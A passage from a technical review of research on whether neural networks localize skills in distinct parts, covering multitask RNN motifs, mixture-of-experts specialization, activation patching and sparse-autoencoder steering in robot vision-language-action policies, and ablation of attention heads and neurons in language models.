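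Having so few connections did help Soligo and colleagues find a flaw in another agent, which played Pong. Its network formed a single module, with strong connections from the input for the opponent's paddle. The training opponent followed the ball, so the agent could use the paddle's position as a substitute for the ball's. It could therefore have failed against an opponent that played differently. When the researchers removed the paddle input and retrained, agents could still win every game.

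The study is good evidence that training can produce functional modules in an agent. But all these networks are very small, and the modules formed because of the penalty, so it is weak evidence that large agents have them by default.

### Reuse of parts smaller than a task

Recurrent networks can form functional groups without a training penalty that encourages modularity. In earlier work, neuroscientists trained a single network on 20 short tasks modeled on animal experiments. Its units formed clusters, and silencing a cluster impaired performance only on tasks that shared some computation. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) investigated why, using networks trained on 15 such tasks.

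In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle, holds it in memory after the input disappears, and then responds. The response must point in the same direction as the input in MemoryPro and in the opposite direction in MemoryAnti. A separate input indicates which task to do.

Driscoll and colleagues found that the networks perform tasks by combining *dynamical motifs*, recurring patterns of changing activity that each carry out one computation. For example, a network stores a direction when its activity settles onto a ring of stable states, where each point represents a direction. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti use the same ring but differ in the step before, when the input moves the activity toward one side of the ring or the other.

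Silencing one cluster of units impaired the network only on tasks with a delayed response. Even in those tasks, its activity was nearly normal while it received the input, and the impairment appeared when it had to respond. Silencing a cluster used in Anti tasks had little effect on Pro tasks.

The motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on one task that required opposite responses and another that required memory. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new input, with one weight per unit, for MemoryAnti, a task that requires both. The networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks that had trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not practiced opposite responses learned much more slowly and less reliably.

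A cluster like this can have one precise job and still seem nonspecific when it is tested on whole tasks. Silencing the units for the memory ring would impair performance on every task that requires remembering a direction, so an experimenter looking for "the MemoryPro module" would conclude that the cluster is not specific.

This reuse seems to conflict with the results from the networks that learned addition twice. The results probably differ because Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all use the same input and output units, apart from the input that indicates the task, whereas each of the two sums had its own. Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain the reuse, because much larger networks without noise also shared motifs.

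Whether the motifs corresponded to groups of units depended on the activation function. When units could take only positive values, each motif used a cluster of units. With the tanh function, which also allows negative values, similar clusters existed but lay along directions that mixed many units. Silencing groups of units one at a time would therefore make a tanh network seem less modular than it is.

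Tasks with unusual computations had their own motifs instead of sharing them with other tasks. Similarly, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four used largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, which involved a sequence and required working memory, used a nearly separate one. Brains may be organized in a similar way. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys on three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of neural activity represented relevant information in several of them.

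### An underwater agent that shares almost everything

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) applied weight masks to a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle toward a chosen species, such as a crab or an octopus. The network has one extra input for each target, and the researchers trained a separate mask for each. Of the weights that at least one mask kept, 98.23 percent were kept by every mask and 1.45 percent by only one. About 85 percent of these target-specific weights connected the target inputs to the first hidden layer.

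This is close to the arrangement in agents that receive a skill code. But these figures probably overstate how many weights a typical robot's skills would share. The tasks differed only in which colored square the vehicle had to find, and the full network had learned a mediocre policy that did about equally well on all of them. The masks also removed only about a third of the weights, so they may have kept many that no task needed, and these would count as shared.

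The researchers also tested a simpler grid world, where the agent collected objects of a given color. There, 96.84 percent of the remaining weights were common to all tasks and 1.58 percent belonged to only one. Even so, most subnetworks did best on their own color. A very small share of the weights can therefore determine which target the agent pursues, although reaching it depends on nearly all of them. Deleting those few weights might stop an agent from pursuing a particular target on command but would leave its ability to navigate.

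### Communities in language models

In language models, the candidate modules are often whole components of the architecture. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) examined three models from the Llama family. They used pruning to estimate which components mattered for each of many question sets, and linked each set to the cognitive skills it requires. From these links they built a network in which components are close if they matter for similar skills, then divided it into communities with the Louvain algorithm.

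The communities had distinct mixes of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the components they depend on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The researchers then fine-tuned only the components in the community associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen components, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all components worked best.

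This result suggests that knowing which components a skill depends on doesn't help much in training it. The result is weaker evidence about where existing skills are, because a model may be able to learn a skill in components it didn't previously use for that skill. The links between skills and components are also indirect. If a question set requires both memory and language, the components that matter for answering it become associated with both skills.

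### Do experts specialize?

Mixture-of-experts models seem to have modules built in. A router chooses which experts process each token, so one expert might handle code and another medicine. Studies disagree about how much experts specialize. *MoE Lens* (2026) identifies domain-specific experts in DeepSeekMoE, an open model, and finds that a single expert's output can approximate the layer's full output when the model predicts the next token. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that a "standing committee" of experts is active whatever the domain. It also cites earlier findings that experts are often polysemantic and that routing only weakly matches human categories.

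The degree to which experts specialize by language varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers favored each expert for Hebrew and for English text. In a Qwen model, routers measurably favored 56.2 percent of experts for one language over the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Neither model had been fine-tuned when they were compared.

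Whether an expert counts as specialized also depends on what one measures. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes the tokens an expert receives from the tokens its output makes more likely. An expert could receive mostly medical text but contribute only grammar, which would make it specialized by the first measure but not the second.

Specialization can also exist inside experts that look mixed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected neurons that were important for exactly one domain and measured how they were spread across experts:

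enrichment = (domain's share of such neurons in one expert) / (its share in all experts)

If code accounts for 10 percent of domain-specific neurons overall but 30 percent of those in one expert, code's enrichment in that expert is 3. Every domain had enriched experts in every layer examined, but those experts also contained neurons for other domains. Removing a whole expert to delete one domain could therefore damage several, so removing only that domain's neurons would be more precise. Neither routing nor enrichment shows what a model would lose without an expert, since other experts might replace it.

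## Robot policies: a skill or a stored movement

A behavior that looks like a skill may be only a stored movement. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a robot policy that puts a can of soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimeters to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. It had apparently learned a movement to the basket's usual position.

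A general skill works wherever the objects are, whereas a stored movement leads to positions from the training data. If the objects stay in their usual places, ablation can't distinguish the two, because removing either one stops the robot from delivering soup. But removing one stored movement might leave others that deliver soup from different positions.

### How a VLA produces movement

Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build them by taking a vision-language model, a transformer already trained on images and text, and training it to imitate recordings of robots doing tasks. For a single arm, an action is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

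OpenVLA produces these numbers the way a language model produces words. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and outputs seven tokens, each identifying the bin for one number. A variant, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs the numbers directly.

Other VLAs add a second transformer, the *action expert* (unrelated to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model). In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction. The action expert has one token for each of the next 50 actions. It turns random noise into actions in ten steps, using a method called flow matching. Each of its 18 layers can read PaliGemma's activations. In the smaller SmolVLA, only every other layer of the expert reads the vision-language model. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 also has a separate action generator, with 16 layers.

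This architecture suggests a division of labor, in which the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement.

### Neurons for "up" and "slow"

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable controls in single neurons. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Applying the model's output matrix to this vector shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Training on robot data had converted fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions, and many of the others still made groups of related words more likely.

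The researchers chose 10 or 20 neurons with a common theme and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. The gripper moved 28 percent farther on average when they fixed "fast" neurons than when they fixed "slow" ones. Fixing "up" neurons had about twelve times as much effect in late layers as in early ones.

In experiments with a real arm, Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that outputs action tokens, on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but activating the "high" and "fast" neurons changed little. Adding these words to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the neurons. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified actions, so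 the speed result describes what the steered policy would have done next at each step.

These neurons influence how the robot moves. But a movement can be made slower or higher whether it is stored or produced by a general skill, so the experiments don't show which of the two the policy learned.

A fixed activation can also ruin the task, for example by lifting a mug into the top of a microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore adjusted the strength α at every step, using the error e between the target and the current speed or height:

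α_t = K_P e_t + K_I Σe + K_D (e_t − e_{t−1})

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error, and the K's are fixed weights. They also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, separately for each task. The tests used OpenVLA on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. When the goal was to move faster, the averages over the four suites were:

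| Steering | Success rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| Feedback formula | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

For height, success was 27.4 percent with the fixed strength, 71.0 percent with the formula and 73.9 percent with the learned controller. The adaptive methods kept success high on LIBERO while barely changing the average speed. The learned controller was also rewarded for completing the task, which may explain why it did better than the unsteered policy.

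The trade-off looked more favorable on tasks from another dataset, BridgeData V2. There the learned controller raised speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40 to 48.9 percent. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s, but only 14.9 percent of attempts succeeded.

### Copying one task's movement into another

Grant and colleagues tried to distinguish a skill from a stored movement with activation patching over whole episodes. While a policy faced the scene for task B, they overwrote its activations H at chosen layers, at every time step t, with those from task A:

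H_t (task B) ← H_t (task A)

In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at all 50 action tokens. They reasoned that the policy would use what it saw in scene B if the activations represented a general task, and that the robot would repeat its movement from task A if the activations represented a path.

To score the result, they compared the direction of each new action with the actions from the two original runs:

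Δ = cos(new action, action in A) − cos(new action, action in B)

The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the new action has a cosine of 0.9 with A's and 0.2 with B's, Δ is 0.7, which counts as following A. The *override rate* is the share of cases in which Δ is positive, excluding ties (Δ between −0.05 and 0.05).

Leaving out ties can make a large difference. If 40 of 100 comparisons clearly favor A and the other 60 are ties, the override rate is 100 percent. This is roughly what happened with X-VLA, a model with a single pathway for generating actions:

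| Model | Success at task B | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 57.0% | not reported |

The π0.5 result comes from 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA's 52.1 percent combines a rate of 78.6 percent for copying into its action expert with one of 25.6 percent for copying into its vision-language model. The expert's rate is the fairer comparison with π0.5. GR00T's rate depends heavily on the measure, and fell from 57.0 to 6.7 percent when Grant and colleagues compared the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's actions and included ties. Copying always disrupted task B, but it did not always reproduce task A.

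In π0.5, the content of the activations clearly mattered. Random vectors of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. An equal blend of the two runs' activations was enough to make the robot follow A in 34 of 35 episodes. When A's activations made up a quarter of the blend, the robot followed A in only 4 episodes, but its success at task B fell from 34 episodes to 19.

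The experiment is weaker evidence that π0.5 had only stored a path. Overwriting the last two layers leaves scene B almost no way to influence the action. Grant and colleagues found that if the expert also started from the same random noise, the copied activations reproduced the recorded action exactly. Even a policy with a perfectly general skill must compute a specific movement by its last layers, so copying that movement would also send the arm to the old position. The override rate was still between 70 and 87 percent when the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, so it doesn't require a coherent path either.

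In a repeat of the experiment, π0.5 controlled a real arm, a UR10e, and had learned seven tabletop tasks, including putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. With activations copied from the stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although the instruction was to put the toy in the bowl. With activations copied from the toy task and an instruction to stack blocks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials and failed in the rest because it lost its grip on the soft toy. Without copying, the arm never did the task it wasn't instructed to do.

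The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position. In all 50 trials with copied activations, the arm grasped and released at the old position. It closed on empty air or picked up another block if one was there. Without copied activations, the same policy reached for the object in its new place. The late layers therefore contained a movement tied to coordinates, while the whole policy could adjust that movement to visual input.

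### Moving the objects and changing the instruction

Tests that don't alter the network give better evidence of stored movements. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, where moving the objects lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent. In one of their own long tasks, the policy failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighboring groups.

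π0.5 also relied surprisingly little on the wording of the instruction. Changing the name of the object had no significant effect on where the gripper ended up. When the instruction told the policy *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a probe could classify the kind of instruction from its activations with more than 99 percent accuracy, so the information was readable even where it had little influence.

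Instructions mattered more when one scene allowed several tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success fell from 91.0 to 31.6 percent in a suite where the objects largely reveal the task, and from 92.6 to 5.8 percent in one where ten tasks share a single scene. A policy would show this pattern if it used the scene to select a familiar movement and needed language only to choose between several.

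More demonstrations may not solve the problem. Grant and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and copied activations overrode the task equally often in all three. The researchers expect more varied demonstrations to help, but their experiment changed only the number of demonstrations.

### Selecting a goal and generating a movement

The vision-language model does seem to select the goal. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words, then added one direction to the activations at those words in an early layer of PaliGemma, its vision-language model. They computed this direction from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler. With the direction added, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction. It succeeded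 in 139 episodes with the real instruction.

Similar changes worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, words and actions in a single stack of layers. All the directions came from tasks the policies could already do in the same scene. So the experiment shows that researchers can select a known goal this way, but not that they can create a new one or override a competing instruction.

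Other results suggest that the movement comes from the action expert. Copying activations into SmolVLA's expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while copying them into its vision-language model usually made the arm stall. Probes also recovered the robot's physical state much better from the expert than from the vision-language model.

Within the expert, however, a movement seems to depend on many dimensions at once rather than on a few directions. At the last layer of π0.5's expert, Grant and colleagues found the 20 dimensions, out of 1,024, that best distinguished the goals. Replacing these with values from another task left success at 100 percent for three of five pairs of tasks. Replacing 15 dimensions associated with movement also did little, whereas replacing all 1,024 made the robot fail at four of the five tasks. A goal can evidently be read from the expert without being set there.

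### Why averaging the action tokens destroys behavior

Researchers have also looked for skills among SAE features. In language models, they usually train an SAE on one token's activations at a time, but several VLA studies first averaged over tokens. Averaging can erase a movement because each action token represents a different moment. Suppose an activation is +1 at the token for approaching a cup and −1 at the token for moving away from it. The average is 0, and if the researchers write this value back to both tokens, the activation no longer differs between the two moments.

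Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in π0.5's action expert with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, one layer at a time. The average success rate was 89.9 percent for the unmodified policy, 81.3 percent with an SAE that processed tokens separately, and 3.3 percent with one that averaged them. Averaging caused a similarly large drop in OpenVLA-OFT. SmolVLA and GR00T did about equally well with both kinds of SAE, and X-VLA did better with averaging.

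Much of the damage depends on how the researchers write the result back. In one test with OpenVLA-OFT, success rose from 0 to 73.3 percent when they added the SAE's change to the original activations instead of replacing them. Adding the change preserves the differences between tokens. The researchers did not try this with averaging in π0.5.

### General and memorized features

Averaging may also affect how general the features look. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) divides features into general ones, active across many episodes, and memorized ones, active in only a few episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred were. That would suggest the policies mostly store particular episodes.

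Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute this conclusion because Swann and colleagues had averaged all of a frame's tokens into one vector. They trained SAEs on separate tokens and named each feature by a fixed rule, based on two scores:

precision = (times the feature is active and the concept is true) / (times the feature is active)

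recall = (times the feature is active and the concept is true) / (times the concept is true)

If a feature is active in 50 cases and the gripper is about to close in 45 of them, the feature's precision for "gripper closing next" is 0.9. If the gripper is about to close in 150 cases overall, the feature's recall is 0.3. A feature kept its name only if both scores stayed high enough in new episodes, and many did. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, holding one named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named way in at least 92 percent of steps, compared with at most 25 percent before.

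The two findings may be compatible. A feature such as "gripper closing next" can be general even if the policy has memorized the sequence of movements that puts soup in a basket. A list of general features therefore does not show that the policy has learned a whole task as a general skill.

Such features are already useful for monitoring. Ahmed and colleagues tracked how long each named feature stayed active and how often it switched on and off, then combined these measurements into a warning score. For π0.5, the score separated failures from successes about as well as the full activations did (0.991 against 0.988, where 1 is perfect), with half as many false alarms. Because the score is a weighted sum, one can also see which features contributed most. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy is probably closing the gripper too early.

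Deleting a feature is less precise. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, chose features by their relation to events instead of their average activity. They found key moments in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release, and ranked features by whether their activity spiked or changed level at those moments. Then they set one feature at a time to zero:

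| Part of the policy | Unmodified success | Event-related features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma | about 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

The features in OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert were clearly important, but not specific to one task. Removing a feature chosen for one task lowered success on other tasks in the same suite by nearly the same amount. In PaliGemma, removing a single feature had little effect, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

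Scaling a feature was sometimes more useful than removing it. Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert feature by 1.5 in each of two bowl-placement tasks, and the robot lifted the bowl 6 to 7 centimeters higher without a failure in 50 trials. One of the two features came from the random group, so finding it did not require the event ranking.

### When one direction is enough

Adding a multiple of one direction to an activation can only move it along a line. That is enough to control a single quantity, such as height, or to choose between two targets. A controller needs at least two independent directions to specify any point on a table, and at least three to specify any point above it.

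An ordinary SAE would split such a position among several features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses *block-sparse featurizers*, in which each feature has several coordinates that switch on and off together:

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

For each active feature g, z_g is a short list of numbers and D_g contains the directions they multiply. The magnitude of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which value the feature has. Some three-dimensional features in π0.5 and MolmoAct2, another VLA, tracked the gripper's position or opening.

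In one test, two objects stood at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers tried to make the robot reach for the one that the instruction had not named. They measured how much of the effect of replacing the full activations they could reproduce with a few features, in scenes they had not used to choose those features:

| What they changed | Three-dimensional features | Ordinary SAE features |
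|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 2.2 features, 83.8% | 3.5 features, 81.9% |
| The objects in the image | 20.4 features, 84.6% | 36.3 features, 97.3% |
| The target position | 1 feature, 99.7% | 1 feature, 98.2% |

One ordinary feature was enough for the target position, probably because the robot had only two places to choose between. For the object's name, there were fewer of the larger features, but they used more dimensions in total. The 2.2 blocks of three coordinates use 6.6 dimensions, compared with 3.5 for the single directions.

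While the policy was carrying out an instruction to put one object in a basket, changing the features at the object's name made it choose the other object in all 60 trials and finish the task in 93.3 percent of them, compared with 88.3 and 75.0 percent for ordinary SAE features. The positions of the objects and the basket varied randomly, so a single stored path could not explain these successes. This is some of the best evidence that a VLA can have a general skill whose goal researchers can change separately.

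Whether one direction is enough also depends on how a network distributes information over tokens. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues could restore the goal by adding the same direction at every word of the filler instruction. In SmolVLA, this failed in all 150 attempts, but adding a different vector at each word worked in 26 of 50. Someone who tried only a single direction would have missed SmolVLA's goal representation.

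Researchers can also use a feature to change a skill through training. The study of block-sparse featurizers found a feature in π0.5 that was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp, both in recorded demonstrations and on a real robot. The researchers removed no part of the network. Instead, they retrained the policy, excluding from the training objective the 1.4 percent of data where this feature was most active. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the new policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for a policy trained on all the data. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 14.3 and 1.9 seconds.) Excluding a similar amount of data at random increased the delay only to 4.3 seconds. The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary pick-and-place trials.

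## Attention heads and neurons in language models

Language models have skills that people already name and score, such as arithmetic and writing code, so researchers can test directly whether each skill has its own parts of the network. Two studies have results that seem to disagree, but both can be right because the studies removed different parts and measured different things. Bair and colleagues found that the math ability of several models depends on a handful of attention heads. Michaud and colleagues found that, after some retraining, it made little difference whether they had removed the neurons that seemed least relevant to a skill or a random set.

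### Searching for heads with random knockouts

The obvious way to find the heads a skill needs is to remove each one in turn and rerun the benchmark. Choosing five heads this way takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 runs for Llama-3.1-8B. Bair and colleagues managed with as few as 100. In each run they switched off a random set of heads and recorded the score. They then estimated one number x for each head, the change in score from removing it, so that

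score ≈ β₀ + (sum of x over the removed heads)

where β₀ is the score with every head in place. With 1,024 unknowns and only 100 runs, many solutions fit the data. The researchers chose one with Lasso regression, which minimizes

(1/2M) Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ Σ|x|

Here M is the number of runs. As in a sparse autoencoder, the second term sets most of the values to zero.

This works if only a few heads matter (sparsity) and if removing several heads lowers the score by about the sum of the drops from removing each alone (additivity). In the math search on Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 100 runs removed about 2 percent of the heads, so each head was removed in about two runs. If removing one head lowers the score by 30 points and removing the others has no effect, those two runs stand out. But if either of two heads can do the same job, the score drops only when both are removed.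 The chance of that happening in at least one of the 100 runs is about 4 percent (100 × 0.02²), so the search would nearly always miss such a pair.

Additivity is also only approximate in real models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examined GPT-2 XL after removing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving an answer. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the drop, and about half of that came from the remaining components contributing more.

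The search still found heads with large effects:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Points lost without five heads | Share of accuracy lost | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
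| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 0.2 |

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize skills more strongly, but the math results don't support this well. The share of the original accuracy that is lost shrinks with model size in the Llama models and shows no trend in the Qwen models.

Localization also varied between skills. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by only 11.7 points. At the other extreme, removing a single head in layer 11 reduced the number of swear words the model produced by 82 percent on a small set of prompts that asked for them.

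In all four general benchmarks, the model chooses between given answers, whereas in GSM8K it must write out a solution. Heads that help with any long answer could therefore be mistaken for math heads. This is unlikely in Llama-3.1-8B, because disabling the heads found with GSM8K also lowered the model's score by 60.2 points on a set of plain calculations that don't require long answers. The researchers report no such check for Qwen-2.5-7B, the model with the largest loss.

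### What the math heads do

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 lowers the score by 35 points, most of the drop from removing all five heads. The other three heads vary from one search to the next. With 100 runs, the method found on average only a third of the top five heads identified by removing heads one at a time.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found these two heads when they traced how several models answer simple arithmetic questions in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where the model produces its answer. Neurons in the middle and late MLP layers then compute the result, each following a rough rule that applies to some combinations of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer 16 head attends mainly to the first number and the layer 15 head to the second.

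Some of the neurons that use these numbers are nearby. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model, 0.2 percent of that layer, that carry out addition. They also help with questions such as what time it will be in a certain number of hours. On one version of that question, the researchers compared four conditions:

| Layer 18 neurons | Accuracy |
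|---|---|
| All intact | 86.3% |
| Only the 28 addition neurons | 78.8% |
| All except the 28 | 48.4% |
| The 28 with their signs reversed | 16.7% |

The 28 neurons account for nearly all of layer 18's contribution, but the model still gets almost half the answers right without them, so other layers must contribute too.

This explains why the math heads are necessary but not sufficient for arithmetic. They pass the numbers to the neurons, which do the addition.

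### Heads that many tasks need

When Bair and colleagues searched for the heads behind a particular skill, they sometimes found universal heads, which they left out of these results and studied separately. The specificity they report therefore depends partly on this filtering.

Removing a universal head makes a model behave strangely as well as less accurately. Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on math problems. On the MBPP programming problems, it wrote a function that checks for prime numbers regardless of the question. Its scores for swearing and rhyming barely changed, though, so even this head isn't needed for every task.

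*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model fail on many kinds of benchmarks. When neurons were chosen at random in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nearly 10 percent of the model's neurons had to be removed to bring four benchmark scores to zero. Someone searching for the neurons behind one skill would probably find keystone neurons first.

Bair and colleagues' search for hazardous knowledge shows another way to misidentify a head. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five best candidate heads for each subject lowered the score by only 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity.

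Judged by the biology score alone, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B appeared to localize this knowledge much better. Removing one head in its first layer cut that score from 64.5 to 23.4 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But removing the same head also lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same format, by 36.7 points, and the score on GSM8K by only 1.3. The researchers suggest that the head helps the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject. A developer who checked only WMDP could therefore conclude that the model had lost its dangerous knowledge when it might still be able to explain the same facts in ordinary text.

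### Two skills that share neurons

Michaud and colleagues started with an artificial task, compositional sparse parity, in which they knew exactly how the skills were related. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few are control bits, and each control bit has its own set of task bits later in the string. If one control bit is on, the network has to report whether its task bits contain an odd number of ones. If several are on, the network has to report whether the total number of ones across their sets is odd.

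Suppose three sets contain 101, 100 and 111. The number of ones is even in the first set and odd in the other two, and the total is six, which is even. A network that has computed the three separate answers can combine them without counting the ones again, because two odd numbers add up to an even number.

Networks seem to learn a composite task by building on simpler ones. In one experiment, the composite task combined four sets of four bits. Of 40 networks that also trained on the four simple tasks, 27 learned the composite one. None of the 40 networks that trained only on the composite task learned it. A skill that builds on simpler skills is likely to share parts with them.

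More surprisingly, unrelated skills also shared parts. In a test with two composite skills that used different bits, the researchers pruned the neurons whose removal changed the error on the first skill least, then retrained the network for 1,000 steps. A network can't learn a composite skill from scratch in so few steps, so if the second skill also recovered, some of its original mechanism must have survived the pruning. The second skill often did recover at least partly, depending on the network's random starting point. Some neurons mattered for both skills, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for keeping the skills separate.

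To reduce the overlap, the researchers continued training with a *group lasso* penalty. They treated all the weights going into and out of a neuron as one group, and added

R = Σ over neurons √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

to the training objective. If two neurons each have two weights of 1, the penalty is √2 + √2, or about 2.83. One neuron with two weights of √2 has the same total of squared weights but a penalty of only 2. The penalty therefore favors using fewer neurons.

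After this training, the first skill fit into fewer neurons and the second could not be recovered at any level of pruning. But the extra training used only examples of the first skill, and the second skill disappeared rather than moving to its own neurons. The experiment shows how to keep one skill and erase another, which is easier than keeping both in separate parts of the network.

### Pruning a language model for Python

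In Llama-3.2-1B, testing every neuron separately would have taken too long, so Michaud and colleagues estimated the effect of removing each part from the slope of the loss L with respect to its weights w:

score = |Σ (∂L/∂w) × (−w)|

If the loss rises by 0.02 for each unit increase in a weight and the weight is 0.5, setting the weight to zero should change the loss by about −0.01. This estimate is accurate only if the slope of the loss stays about the same as the weight goes to zero.

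Researchers pruned half of a language model's MLP neurons and 20 percent of its residual stream coordinates, then retrained it on Python code. At first, the model without its lowest-scoring parts did better than one pruned at random. After 5,365 steps, the first of these matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

This comparison is limited because the scores were poor guides for some parts. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the true effect of removal was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for coordinates of the residual stream, so choosing coordinates by score was almost the same as choosing them at random. This is unsurprising, since no single coordinate is special. The early advantage of the scored pruning also suggests that some neurons mattered more for Python until retraining made up for their loss.

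### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects a claim about localization:

| | Bair and colleagues | Michaud and colleagues (Llama test) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed parts | Five attention heads | Half the MLP neurons, a fifth of the residual stream |
| Question | Does the skill fail without these parts? | Can the remaining parts do the task? |
| Measure | Share of correct answers | Average loss on Python text |
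| Retraining | None | Thousands of steps |

The most important difference may be that Michaud and colleagues didn't remove any attention heads. If Python depended on a few heads as strongly as math does, those heads would have survived both kinds of pruning. So the finding that five heads are necessary is compatible with the finding that many neurons are replaceable.

Benchmark accuracy and average loss also differ in sensitivity. Suppose a math solution contains eight calculations and fails if any one is wrong. If the model gets each right 97 percent of the time, it solves 78 percent of the problems (0.97⁸). If this falls to 89 percent, it solves 39 percent, which is about what happened to Llama-3.1-8B. But if the solution has 150 tokens and each calculation's result is a single token, the average loss rises by about 0.005. A benchmark can therefore reveal a failure at a few crucial tokens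 that would hardly affect the average loss. Python text also draws on many skills, including writing English comments and following naming conventions.

Bair and colleagues measured what a model can do immediately after heads are removed, while the Python test measured what a damaged model can relearn when retrained. Removing the math heads and then retraining the model would show whether other heads can take over. If they can, removing the heads would disable the skill but would not stop someone with access to the weights from restoring it.

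### Small groups of neurons with one job

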